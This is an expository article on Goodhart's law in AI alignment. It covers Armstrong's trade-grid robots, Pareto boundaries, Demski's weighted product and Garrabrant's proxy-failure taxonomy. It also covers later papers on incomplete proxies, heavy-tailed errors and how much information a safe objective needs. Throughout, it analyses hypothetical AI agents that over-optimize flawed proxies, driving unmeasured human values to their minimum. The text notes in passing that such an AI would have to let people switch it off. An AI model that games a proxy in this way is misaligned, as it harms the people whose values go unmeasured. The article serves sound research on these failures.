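*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* prompted a debate about how often such compromises exist. One commenter imagined an AI that mistakes endorphins for all of human value and fills the universe with drugged rats. If its designers split the weight equally between that goal and a different definition of happiness, the AI need not fill half the universe with rats. Happy people have endorphins too, so a future that scores well on the second definition may score nearly as well on the first.

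Demski replied with the example of an AI that is evenly split between maximizing paperclips and maximizing staples. It might look for an object that is a bit of both, a "stapleclip", but this would need the critical features of each, so the smallest possible one may be significantly larger than the smallest paperclip or staple. The AI would then gamble and fill the universe with whichever of the two takes fewer resources to make. Demski concluded that uncertainty doesn't by itself push an AI towards satisfying several goals jointly.

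The AI's choice depends heavily on how much larger a stapleclip is than a paperclip or a staple. If a stapleclip counts fully as both, and paperclips and staples take the same amount of material, the AI will make stapleclips unless each one takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip. So Demski's worry is strongest when the goals have very little in common.

Some options increase one utility function but decrease the other. In Armstrong's second trade grid, a square called L−R gives 1.5 under U_L and −0.1 under U_R, and a square called R−L does the reverse. A turn on L−R has an expected value of 0.501 × 1.5 − 0.499 × 0.1 = 0.7016, so the robot goes there. This lowers U_R, whereas on the original grid the robot only neglected it. The robot would choose L−R over L even if the decrease in U_R were five times as large.

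Armstrong notes that a U_R-maximizer would still have agreed to this beforehand, because it would have expected (1.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.7 per turn, compared with 0.5 on the original grid.

### Rounded and flat boundaries

Armstrong first described the difference between the two trade grids as one between positive-sum and negative-sum interactions. A commenter pointed out that the harmful square has a higher total (1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4) than the compromise square (0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2). Armstrong answered that whether the sum is positive or negative depends on the default outcome used for comparison, but the commenter replied that changing the default shifts both totals equally. Armstrong agreed that the wording was wrong and rewrote the passage.

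The revised post attributes the difference to the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of policies where no reward function's score can be raised without lowering another's. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its scores under U_L and U_R. If the boundary is a quarter circle of radius 1, a robot that assigns 50.1% probability to U_L and 49.9% to U_R picks the point (0.709, 0.706). If the boundary is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the same robot picks (1, 0). Swapping the two probabilities barely changes its choice on the quarter circle but moves its choice on the line to (0, 1).

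A rounded boundary is no protection against a badly mistaken belief, though. On the quarter circle, a robot at 90/10 picks (0.994, 0.110).

The grids themselves have boundaries made of straight edges and corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for a general class of decision problems in which costs are averaged over time. The boundary lies on the surface of a many-sided solid, and each corner corresponds to a policy with no randomness. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum can always do so at a corner, so the number and spacing of the corners are what matter.

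With the compromise squares, the boundary has four corners: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.5), (0.5, 0.7) and (0, 1). The robot still switches abruptly from LR to RL at even odds, but one function gains only 0.2 and the other loses only 0.2. With the harmful squares, the boundary has two corners, and the switch lowers one function by 1.6 per turn.

Yet the second grid is better for a robot that serves both functions. By alternating between L−R and R−L in long blocks, it could give each function almost 0.7 per turn, more than the average of 0.6 on a compromise square. The robot doesn't do this because a straight edge gives it no reason to prefer the middle. It would have a reason if each extra unit of reward were worth less as a function's total grew.

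Researchers who train agents on several rewards at once deliberately do something similar. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that maximize a concave function of their rewards, meaning one with diminishing returns. Such functions can express a preference for fairness or an aversion to risk, but they make learning harder because applying a curved function to a noisy estimate introduces a systematic error. The paper gives a method that overcomes this problem and needs a number of samples that grows roughly as the inverse square of the permitted error.

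Boundaries can also bend inwards if the agent has to commit to one option and can't alternate or randomize. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this case with a simulated submarine that looks for treasure. The more valuable treasures are farther away, and the submarine loses a point for each step. Agents trained with eleven different weightings of treasure against time found only the extreme solutions, even though every treasure was a reasonable choice for somebody. Adjusting the weights can't fix this, because an intermediate option never has the highest weighted sum.

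Armstrong expects flat boundaries to be more common when reward functions are antagonistic than when they merely compete for resources. His example of antagonistic functions is keeping people happy versus negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. A contributor to Shah's newsletter had worried that limited resources alone would put the functions in conflict. Armstrong answered that most of the economy operates under limited resources and is still positive-sum.

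The boundary can be perfectly flat without antagonism. In the original grid, it is flat because the robot can't be in two places at once. Antagonism mainly raises the stakes. If some possible futures are worse than extinction, as Armstrong thinks they may be under certain reward functions, being at the wrong end of the boundary could be much worse than getting nothing.

The commenter who had objected to "negative-sum" suggested that most of Armstrong's other conditions also fit this picture. Following only the most likely function pushes the robot to one end of the boundary, and giving the ideal function too low a probability pushes it towards the wrong end. Leaving out diminishing returns makes the boundary flatter than it should be. Armstrong doubted that normalisation fit, but the commenter showed that rescaling a function has the same effect as changing its probability, a view Armstrong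 liked. For instance, doubling every reward under U_R makes a robot at 50.1/49.9 act as if its beliefs were about 33/67.

### Multiplying the candidates

Demski's weighted product, which uses the probabilities as exponents, changes the robot's rule rather than relying on a round boundary. On the original grid, if the scores are total turns on each square, the robot maximizes (turns on L)^0.501 × (turns on R)^0.499. If we ignore the turns lost in crossing, it does best by spending 50.1% of its time on L and 49.9% on R. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, it would still spend one turn in a hundred on R, whereas on the logarithmic grid it waits more than 10^42 turns.

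Maximizing this product is the same as maximizing a weighted sum of the logarithms of the totals. The rule therefore imposes steep diminishing returns on every candidate, whether or not people's values have that shape. Differences of scale between proxies don't affect the ranking of plans, because multiplying a proxy's scores by 1,000 multiplies every plan's product by the same factor.

The product does need a zero point for every function. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, studies a weighted product to combine several people's preferences, and has to fix this point for each person before multiplying. The choice matters because a plan that gets zero under one reward function scores zero overall, even if that function has a one-in-a-million probability and the plan is excellent under all the others. If a function gives zero to everything the robot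 can do, every plan scores zero, and the robot has no basis for choosing among them.

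## Goodhart taxonomies and other models of proxy failure

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong uses the terms "regressional" and "extremal" Goodhart. They come from Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal once somebody optimizes the proxy. The taxonomy's examples are all about height and basketball.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
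|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error in the proxy | The best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, because the proxy doesn't cause it | Somebody who wants to be taller takes up basketball, because good players are tall |
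| Adversarial | Other agents manipulate the proxy for their own ends | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made these definitions more formal. A regulator cares about a goal G but can only act on a metric M, and allows only states of the world where M is above some threshold. In the regressional case, M is G plus random noise. If G and the noise are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, an option that scores 4 above the mean on M has an expected G only 2 above the mean. The option with the highest M still has the highest expected G, so this kind of failure is mild, but nobody can avoid it without a perfect metric.

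Extremal effects arise when the regulator has fitted too simple a model to the cases seen so far, or when the relationship itself changes, as when the wind is stronger than an instrument can measure properly. Causal effects arise when the regulator intervenes instead of just selecting. For example, building many windmills in a windy place can slow the wind, and a teacher who alters test scores doesn't increase what the students have learned. In adversarial cases, another agent causes the failure, sometimes in response to incentives the regulator set. The standard example is the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

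### Where Armstrong's conditions fit

Armstrong thinks regressional Goodhart often seems manageable because the Bayesian mix and the most likely reward function are nearly the same. He connects some cases of extremal Goodhart to functions that can reach enormous values in unforeseen situations, and he proposes normalising these functions to fix the problem.

This cure works for only some cases of extremal Goodhart. Suppose the true value of x is x − x²/100, and the designers have only seen x between 0 and 5. The straight line "value = x" is accurate to within 0.25 over that range. But at x = 100, the line gives a value of 100, while the true value is zero. Rescaling the line doesn't change where it is highest, so an agent that considers only straight lines will still push x as high as it can. To avoid this, the agent must include the curve among its candidates and give it a reasonable probability.

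The taxonomy classifies the ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. It leaves out diminishing returns and gains from trade, which are facts about the goals and the available options that determine how much is lost when a proxy diverges. The original grid illustrates the difference. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, a thousand such robots will earn about 0.501 per turn on average, which matches each robot's expected reward. About 499 of them will earn nothing, even though no statistical relationship has collapsed. Whether this is a disaster depends on how bad those 499 failures are, which the taxonomy doesn't cover.

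Armstrong's grids leave out causal and adversarial effects. The robot can't tamper with its reward, and there are no other agents. An adversary could easily exploit the robot in the original grid, since a tiny shift in its beliefs can send it to the opposite square.

Demski's reply to Armstrong, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, assesses each kind of Goodharting separately. In it, Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He now thinks the remedy is calibration, which means that systematically raising or lowering the agent's estimates would not improve them. An agent that has repeatedly rated options at 4 and found them to be worth 2 should learn to rate such options at 2. Bayesian updating guarantees calibration only under extra assumptions, such as realizability.

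Demski sees no such guarantee against extremal Goodhart, because an agent becomes calibrated through experience and has little experience of extreme values. To him, adversarial Goodhart seems to require randomization, as it did for the driver choosing between two roads. One method is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options instead of taking the best one. Demski likes that a quantilizing agent can safely optimize harder as it becomes more certain of the utility function.

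He left causal Goodhart aside because it raises wider problems in decision theory, but a commenter argued that mixing several metrics can help with it. Causal failures happen when designers choose a metric that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. If a good share of the metrics in the mixture do cause the goal, then improving those should also raise the correlated metrics, while inflating a correlate won't raise the rest. The commenter wasn't sure how to test this formally.

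Garrabrant suggests using Goodharting as a defense against adversaries. Designers could choose a very simple proxy, such as reaching Mars as fast as possible, and optimize it so hard that any plan that also serves an adversary's hidden goals is too slow to win. *Goodhart Taxonomy* stresses that this is not a good plan. The fastest trip would probably involve accelerations that no passenger could survive, which is another example of extremal Goodhart.

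### Proxies that leave things out

Other researchers have also asked, as Armstrong does, which facts make Goodharting harmful, but using different assumptions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that changes the world on behalf of a human who cares about several of the world's features. More of any feature is better, each feature has a lowest possible level, and limited resources stop the robot from raising them all indefinitely. The human can describe only some of the features, so the robot maximizes a proxy that leaves out the rest.

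If the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these features slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 16. As the system optimizes the proxy, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other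 two are at zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is less than it started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the damage has no limit. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. If a feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough, the condition holds exactly when maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility below any given level.

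One way to satisfy compactness is for each feature to add less utility relative to its cost as it increases. The proof also requires that costs and utilities add up across features and that each extra unit has a minimum cost. Diminishing returns therefore help to guarantee harm in this model, whereas Armstrong presents them as protection. The results are compatible because diminishing returns protect only the features that the agent's objective includes.

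In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth's main example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. An agent that maximizes x alone drives y to zero, which leaves both x and utility at about 4.25.

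If the world starts at (3, 3), with utility 6, this is a loss. The agent can first raise x to 3.58 without changing y, which raises utility to 6.58. By the time x reaches 4, y has fallen to 2 and utility is back at 6. Gaining the last quarter-unit of x then lowers y by two units. But if the world starts at (2, 2), with utility 4, the agent raises utility slightly overall.

Compactness holds from both starting points, so it can't distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. Neth therefore considers it too weak. The theorem guarantees disaster only if y can fall far enough, and in this example y can't fall below zero. If y could fall to −10, utility would end at about −5.7.

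Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and surely proxies can do harm even if there's a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's example maps x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The ranking of states and the agent's mistake stay the same, but compactness fails.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state that maximizes true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lowest level.
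- **Actual Balance:** some missing feature is above its lowest level today, and every affordable state where it is at its lowest level is worse than today.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state. Under Actual Balance, it eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because the best state with no y is worth 4.25.

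A proxy can be harmless when utility is linear. Suppose that x + y can't exceed 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The agent goes to (0, 5), where utility is 10, the maximum. Minimal Balance fails here because the best state contains no x. But if the proxy were x instead, the agent would go to (5, 0) and get only 5. Linear values put the best state at a corner, so Goodharting is safe only if the proxy leads the agent to the right one, as on Armstrong's grid.

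Neth's main model contains no uncertainty, but Armstrong's kind is easy to add. Suppose an agent in the first example thinks utility is either x + y or x alone, and maximizes the Bayesian mix. This mix is x + py, where p is the agent's probability that y matters. If y does matter, the results are as follows.

| Probability that y matters | Final x | Final y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
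| 10% | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 50% | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

If the agent gives y an even chance of mattering, it avoids most of the loss. But starting from (3, 3), it makes things worse unless it gives y at least a 25% chance, and below about 5% it allocates nothing to y. If the limit were x + y ≤ 5 instead, the agent would allocate nothing to y unless it were certain that y mattered. Rounded and flat Pareto boundaries differ in the same way.

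Minimal and Actual Balance don't measure the size of the loss. On the S-shaped scale, moving from (3, 3) to the corner lowers utility only from 0.998 to 0.986, but Actual Balance still holds. The size matters for Armstrong's argument because the ex ante bargain depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. Neth also defines measures of loss, but they need a more definite utility scale. In the original example, maximizing the proxy gives about 2.4 less utility than the best state, so it would be worth sacrificing up to 2.4 units of utility to discover and maximize the true utility function.

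The two papers also differ on remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the human guards against the worst thing the robot could do, the human can only switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the human can do better by regularly changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. They also prove that the robot will reach the best state if it always trades the least important feature for the most important one and holds everything else constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do that.

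Neth's more modest proposal is to stop whenever things start getting worse, then look for a better proxy. From (3, 3), this would stop the agent at 6.58. The proposal depends on someone noticing the decline in time, which is difficult if the effects are delayed or something else could have caused them. An AI would also have to let people switch it off.

### Large errors and too little information

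Neth's conditions concern where the best states lie, but the distribution of a proxy's errors matters too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the goal plus an error. They study how the average goal value among options whose proxy exceeds a threshold changes as that threshold rises. Under benign Goodhart, the proxy becomes uninformative but the average still rises to the goal's maximum. Under weak Goodhart, the average stays below a ceiling that is lower than the maximum, and under strong Goodhart it falls to the goal's minimum.

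If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the result is benign. With a variance of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error, the average goal value approaches 80% of the threshold if the two are independent, and 71% if their covariance is 1.

The problem arises when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Earlier work assumed that the error was independent of the goal, and found that heavier tails made the problem worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. This produces strong Goodhart, and a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. At a threshold of 100, their formula gives an average goal of about one ten-thousandth for one such error distribution and one millionth for another with a lighter tail. The outcome therefore depends on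 which options have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know this in advance because they can't write down the true goal to compare it with the proxy. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how hard developers optimize such systems. Uncertainty about the tail is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the tail is heavy. To support that claim, they argue informally that errors can grow in any of the many directions a proxy leaves unconstrained. They acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions.

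In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. In their model, designers choose a reward function that depends only on outcomes, and a very capable agent finds the policy that maximizes it. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that an agent acting at random could meet. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might miss that threshold by rearranging the world, whereas a robot with random controls would just fall over.

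Their main theorem assumes that:

1. the designers fix the reward function before the agent learns about its environment;
2. the agent then knows its environment and maximizes that function perfectly;
3. what people want is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about;
4. the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

Under these conditions, a safe reward function must contain at least D/a bits of information about people's values. Here *a* is a capable agent's best chance, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the designers need at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues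 suggest that the real requirement could be much larger, because describing a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also applies to a Bayesian mix if the designers fix the weights in advance, since the mix is then just another reward function. The fourth assumption is the most questionable, because it rules out the kind of knowledge that Armstrong wants designers to supply. Somebody who knows that friendship and fun have diminishing returns knows something about an enormous number of outcomes. A second theorem allows outcomes to share a value within clusters, but the clusters must still be independent. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization, and agents that keep learning what people want, to future work.

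They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers can supply, some reward function within that limit will make the agent do better than random behaviour, provided the agent optimizes it only gently. The result holds only if some of the best uninformed policies are better than others in practice. This agrees with Demski's view that imperfect knowledge of a utility function justifies only limited optimization.

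A practical counterpart to the Bayesian mix would be to train an AI against several reward models, which are learned functions that score its outputs. Developers could average the scores, as the mix does, or use the lowest, as in the worst-case rule that Armstrong rejected in 2021. Neth mentions this kind of method and cites Coste and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help reduce overoptimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi also hope that combining metrics will make proxies more robust, but they haven't yet worked out how.

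In the bell-curve model, the benefit of combining metrics depends on whether their errors are independent. If the goal and the error vary equally, an option chosen for a high score on one metric has a true value of about half that score on average. Averaging four metrics with independent errors raises this to 80%, but if all four share one error, it stays at half. Neth makes a similar point about missing features. If nobody can measure beauty, every reward model may leave it out, and neither averaging the models' scores nor taking the lowest will protect it.
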